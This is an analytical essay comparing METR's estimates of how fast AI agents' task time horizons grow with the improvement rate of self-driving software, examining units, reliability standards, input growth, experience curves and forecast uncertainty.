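Driving and software can be put on one scale by converting both to the number of short tasks completed per failure. For a car that fails at a constant rate per mile, doubling the miles per failure also doubles the ten-mile trips per failure, so k is 1. In METR's logistic model, doubling the time horizon divides the odds of failing a given task by about 1.8, so short tasks per failure grow as the horizon to the power 0.87. If the horizon doubles every four months, tasks per failure double every 4.6 months, which is still more than four times as fast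 as METR's 20 months for driving.

The conversion depends on the shape of the fitted curve for short tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites fits by Hamilton that use a different curve, the Weibull. In those fits, the chance of failing a short task is proportional to its length raised to a power, which is between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading systems. With these powers, a doubling time of four months becomes 4.4 to 6.7 months. The difference in units can therefore explain some of the gap between driving and software, but probably not most of it.

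Progress has no meaningful doubling time on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI system's ability on such a scale, directly from its successes and failures. Adding 10 to every ability and every task difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, but it turns a rise from 5 to 10, which is a doubling, into a rise from 15 to 20, which is not. After rescaling, the abilities lined up almost exactly with METR's horizons on a logarithmic axis, so the same progress is exponential in hours of human work and roughly linear in ability.

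A doubling time can depend heavily on how performance is converted to human time, as an example from chess shows. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, describes a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that turns chess ratings into time horizons. By this calculation, the chess programs of the early 1990s had horizons of hours or days, and modern ones have horizons of decades. Ho calls the relationship between rating and time speculative. If each extra rating point added twice as much to the logarithm of the horizon, the doubling time would be half as long, even though the programs played no better.

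### The 50% standard

Ho also argues that real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or more, and gives self-driving cars as the classic example. METR agrees that some tasks need at least 98% before they are worth automating. Nobody would ride in a car with a 50% chance of a dangerous failure, so a 50% standard seems barely relevant to driving.

If a car fails at a constant rate and averages m miles between failures, it has a probability p of driving m × (−ln p) miles without a failure. At p = 50%, that distance is m × ln 2, which is the ln 2 step in METR's conversion. The table applies the formula to version 14 of Tesla's software, which averages 1,950 miles per critical disengagement in the owners' tracker. The last two columns are for an AI system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. They use METR's logistic model with its average slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length.

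| Chance of success | Distance for the car | Times shorter than at 50% | Task length for the AI system | Times shorter than at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,350 miles | 1 | 12 hours | 1 |
| 80% | 435 miles | 3.1 | 2.4 hours | 5 |
| 90% | 205 miles | 6.6 | 57 minutes | 13 |
| 99% | 20 miles | 69 | 3.6 minutes | 200 |
| 99.9% | 2 miles | 693 | 15 seconds | 2,900 |

Raising the required probability of success from 50% to 99.9% shortens the car's distance 693-fold. This factor depends only on the two probabilities, so it is the same for every version of the software, and the doubling time doesn't change. A chart of 99.9% distances would look almost flat on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis it would be the 50% line moved down by 9.4 doublings. Ord (2025) makes the same point about AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* If agents fail at a constant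 rate per minute of human work, halving that rate doubles their time horizon at every required probability of success.

For cars on one kind of road, then, the objection is wrong about the trend but right about the level, which matters a great deal. At one doubling a year, Tesla's software would take 9.4 years to go from a 50% chance of covering a given distance to a 99.9% chance. At METR's doubling time of 20 months, it would take nearly 16 years.

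On a mixture of roads, the standard can also affect the trend. Suppose half of all trips are entirely in cities, where a car averages 20 miles between failures, and half are entirely on highways, where it averages 200. The car has a 50% chance of covering 36 miles without a failure. If the highway average doubles, that distance rises by 25%, to 45 miles. The distance it has a 99.9% chance of covering rises by only 5%, because most failures in the first few hundred feet of a trip happen in cities. Improvement on easy roads can therefore increase the 50% distance much more than the distance at the standard a driverless car has to meet.

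In METR's model, horizons at different success rates have the same doubling time only if the slope stays constant. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every four months for two years. The 99.9% horizon then doubles every 3.1 months if the slope rises from 0.6 to 0.7 over that time, and every 6.5 months if the slope falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

The evidence for a steady slope is fairly good up to 80%. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. METR later found that one slope shared by all systems predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a separate slope for each. The 80% horizon itself is much less certain. According to Zhao, Moss's model, which allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, changes it by about a factor of ten.

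Almost no evidence exists for estimating a 99.9% horizon. When METR tried giving Claude Opus 4.6 perfect scores on short tasks, its 50% horizon fell but its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Extending the fitted curves to 99.9% gives a horizon of less than half a second before the change and around 20 seconds or more after it. METR estimates that measuring even a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect system would score 98% and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

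### Constant failure rates and human standards

Ord's constant failure rate is disputed for software. In 2026 he concluded that AI agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on, but Zhao argues that horizon curves can't establish this. If some kinds of task are harder per minute than others, averaging them produces the same curve as a declining failure rate would, even if the rate is constant within each task.

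Zhao suggests using repeated attempts instead. If the failure rate is constant within tasks, a system should be as likely to succeed twice at one-hour tasks as once at two-hour tasks. In METR's original data, all five leading systems were more likely to succeed twice at the one-hour tasks. This could mean that the failure rate rises during a task, or that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty. On METR's revised tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

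Driving data can show more directly than METR's data whether failures become more or less common as a task gets longer. A 20-mile drive contains a 10-mile drive, so a log of where each failure happened would show how the failure rate changes with distance. METR's data can't be used this way because a two-hour software task doesn't contain a one-hour version of itself, and the data never include the same task at two lengths.

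*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing the fixed 50% success rate with human reliability. The horizon is then the longest task on which an AI system does as well as METR's human testers. This horizon has grown much faster than the 50% horizon, partly because people also fail more often at longer tasks, so the standard gets easier to meet as the horizon grows.

If both success rates follow logistic curves with fixed slopes, the point where they cross is proportional to the AI system's 50% horizon raised to the power b/(b − a), where b is the system's slope and a is the human one. With slopes of 0.6 and 0.3, the power is 2, so the crossing point doubles in half the time the 50% horizon takes. If the slopes become equal and the AI system is ahead, the curves never cross and the horizon defined by their crossing point is infinite. According to the discussion in *Claude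 now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the slope for Claude 4.5 has basically caught up with the human one.

The human curve is a weak standard for software. Ho points out that many testers failed because they lacked expertise or gave up, and that their pay encouraged quick guesses. The standard for driving is much firmer because it comes from millions of ordinary drivers over trillions of miles.

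### Distance to the goal

The time needed to reach a target is the doubling time multiplied by log2(target/current level). The next table starts from Tesla's 1,950 miles per critical disengagement in June 2026 and uses three targets. The first is Roth's estimate of the level at which a company can remove the safety driver. The second is the distance people drive per police-reported crash, which Templeton (2026) puts at roughly 500,000 miles. The third is roughly the distance people drive per death.

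| Target | Doublings needed | At 12 months each | At 20 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 miles | 4.6 | 4.6 years | 7.7 years |
| 500,000 miles | 8.0 | 8.0 years | 13.3 years |
| 100 million miles | 15.6 | 15.6 years | 26.1 years |

Only the first target is for critical disengagements. Measuring progress toward the other two in the same way assumes that every critical disengagement would have been a crash or a death. If only one in ten would have become a police-reported crash, the software would already average 19,500 miles per crash, and the second target would be 4.7 doublings away. If the share were one in 100, that target would be 1.4 doublings away.

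Templeton warns that people see a car complete 200 perfect drives in a row and think it is almost ready, when it is only 1% of the way there. That is true in miles, but going from one drive per failure to 200 takes 7.6 doublings, and going from 200 to 20,000 takes another 6.6. If progress is exponential, the car has already had more than half the development time it needs, compared with 1% if progress is linear.

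The usual goal for software, a horizon of one working month, is much closer. Kwa and colleagues take a working month to be 167 hours. Getting there from a horizon of 16 hours requires 3.4 doublings, which would take ten months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or nearly two years if it doubles every 207 days.

The software goal is close partly because it allows the AI system to fail half the time. With METR's average slope, requiring 99.9% success would add 11.5 doublings, for a total of 14.9, nearly as many as the 15.6 that self-driving cars need to go from 1,950 miles to 100 million. Much of the apparent difference in how far each field has to go therefore comes from requiring far less reliability of software.

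For distant goals, an error in the doubling time matters far more than an error in the current level. If Tesla's true figure were half the 1,950 miles, each target would be reached one doubling later, a delay of 12 to 20 months. Using a 20-month doubling time instead of a 12-month one delays the third target by more than ten years. The working month is a nearer goal, and halving the current horizon adds 30% to the wait. METR's estimates for individual systems have often been uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, so the starting level matters more for the software forecast.

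Fields can also differ in level but grow at the same rate. METR found a 50-fold gap between operating a computer and writing software, which is 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, computer use was almost two years behind writing software.

### Calendar time, experience and money

Comparing growth per year ignores how much work each field put in. In 1936 Theodore Wright described how the cost of building aeroplanes fell with experience. In the general form known as Wright's law, cost c falls as a power of cumulative output x:

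c = a x^(−w)

In the general form of Moore's law, cost instead falls exponentially with time. Sahal pointed out in *A theory of progress functions* (1979) that the two laws agree if output grows exponentially. If x doubles every D years, it is proportional to 2^(t/D), so c is proportional to 2^(−wt/D) and halves every D/w years.

Suppose w is 0.5 in two fields, but experience doubles every year in one and every three months in the other. The first field halves its costs every two years and the second every six months. This fourfold difference comes entirely from how quickly they gain experience, since each doubling of experience cuts costs by the same percentage in both.

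Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik tested several such rules on past data for 62 technologies in *Statistical basis for predicting technological progress* (2013). Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind, according to the abstract quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). The two laws performed similarly because output had tended to grow exponentially, as in Sahal's argument. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and that the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

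Because the two rules fit the past about equally well, a record of steady growth seldom shows whether time or experience was responsible. But if experience stops growing exponentially, Moore's law predicts that costs will keep halving at the same rate, while Wright's law predicts that they will fall more slowly.

The available figures for driving and software look more alike when progress is measured per doubling of input than per year. Waymo's test miles in California and its miles per disengagement had the same doubling time from 2016 to 2020, so each doubling of test miles went with one doubling of miles per disengagement. For software, Kwa and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every 6 to 10 months, while the time horizon doubled about every 7 months. Each doubling of computing power went with 0.9 to 1.5 doublings of the time horizon.

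This is only suggestive, because test miles and computing power are different kinds of input, and neither was the only input its field used. AI developers also found better algorithms, for example. But on these figures, the threefold difference in yearly rates of progress could mostly reflect how fast each field increased its input.

Wright's law has also been applied more broadly than it was at first. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. Self-driving companies keep changing their designs. If Waymo's new vehicle did cause the drop in 2021, experience with the old one did not fully carry over.

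Measuring progress per dollar can also change the comparison. Suppose that each doubling of performance takes twice the computing power in software and twice the test miles in driving. After three doublings, each field has used eight times the input. If the price of computing power halves in the meantime while the cost of a test mile stays the same, spending rises fourfold in software and eightfold in driving. Software then gets 1.5 doublings of performance for each doubling of spending, while driving gets one.

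### Rates across many technologies

Christopher Magee and his collaborators have compared yearly improvement rates across many technologies. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists rates that Benson and Magee computed for 28 technological domains. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) extended the work to domains covering 97% of US patents. They estimated each domain's improvement rate from how central its patents are in the patent citation network. The fastest-improving domains were mostly software-based.

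Given that pattern, it would be unsurprising if pure software improved faster than self-driving, which also depends on sensors and vehicles. But these rates are predicted from patents, so they can't replace a record of how often self-driving cars fail. They also don't help classify self-driving, which is largely a software problem.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall exponentially, at rates that differ between technologies. They treat each year's change in the logarithm of cost as an average plus a random shock. In the simplest version, with independent shocks of standard deviation σ, a forecast τ years ahead based on m yearly changes has a variance of

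σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the estimated average, which grows with every year of extrapolation.

From 2016 to 2020, the four yearly changes in the natural logarithm of Waymo's miles per disengagement have a σ of 0.36. If its average growth had continued from the 2020 figure, Waymo would have reached about 272,000 miles per disengagement in 2025. With so few data, the 95% interval for 2025 runs from about 6,000 to 13 million miles, and the actual figure, 19,234, is well inside it. The interval for 2021 runs from about 13,000 to 168,000 miles, but the actual figure fell to 8,000 that year, below even this wide interval.

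A doubling time based on a few years of data needs an uncertainty interval before it can be compared with another. Waymo's four changes fit an exponential curve fairly well, but they were still consistent with almost any outcome five years later.

### The same kind of system, years and tasks

METR compared the best AI systems of each period with Tesla, which probably wasn't the leader in driving. A company that is behind may improve faster than the leader by adopting methods that already work, or more slowly because it lacks the leader's equipment or data, so its doubling time may differ from that of the best self-driving system. The software record is also incomplete, since METR sometimes skips releases.

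The choice of years can change the comparison even more. METR's doubling time for Tesla, 20 months, is nearly seven times its doubling time for AI systems released since 2024. With the tracker's record up to 2026 and AI systems released since 2023, the ratio is less than three. With only the tracker's last 14 months and AI systems released since 2024, it is about 1.5. Those 14 months are too short a period, and too affected by the change of car computer, to show that self-driving is now improving nearly as fast as AI systems.

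The operating area also has to stay the same. Suppose a car averages 10,000 miles per failure on easy roads and 1,000 on hard ones, and at first drives only on easy roads. Two years later, both figures have quadrupled, and the company has moved half its mileage to hard roads. The car's overall average has fallen to about 7,300 miles per failure, even though its average on each type of road has doubled every year.

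Changing the set of software tasks can distort the record in the same way, as when METR's revision in January 2026 made the trend steeper. But differences in difficulty don't always affect the rate of growth. Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in changing environments, than on less messy ones, but improved at a similar pace on both.

Using one method in every field also helps. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated time horizons for AI models answering without writing out their reasoning first. Across its task categories, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days, a much narrower spread than the one METR found across nine benchmarks and Tesla's data. Even this spread may be mostly noise, since the overall doubling time with one benchmark left out was 319 days, with an interval from 155 to 612. None of the categories was driving, so the result can't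 show how much of driving's slower growth came from METR's separate method for driving, but it suggests that small differences between fields aren't worth interpreting.

### A checklist for driving and software

METR's comparison meets these conditions fairly well on units and on the 50% standard. It meets them less well on the choice of system and years, and it doesn't adjust for how fast each field increased its inputs.

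| Question | Driving | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Can the measure be converted to failures on a fixed task? | Yes, if the mix of roads stays the same | Roughly, depending on the fitted curve |
| Does the trend hold at the standard required? | Yes at a constant failure rate; uncertain on mixed roads | Similar at 50% and 80%; unknown at 99.9% |
| How many doublings remain? | 4.6 to 15.6 from 1,950 miles, depending on the event | 3.4 from 16 hours to a working month at 50%; about 15 at 99.9% |
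| How fast did inputs grow? | Waymo's California test miles doubled every 19 months to 2020 | Training compute doubled every 6 to 10 months |
| Does the record follow the best system? | Tesla's probably doesn't; Waymo's has a break in 2021 | Mostly, though METR skips some releases |
| Do the years match? | Tesla's record starts in 2022 | METR's starts in 2019, so only the later part matches |
| Did the tasks stay the same? | No, drivers choose where to use the system | No, METR changed its tasks in 2026 |
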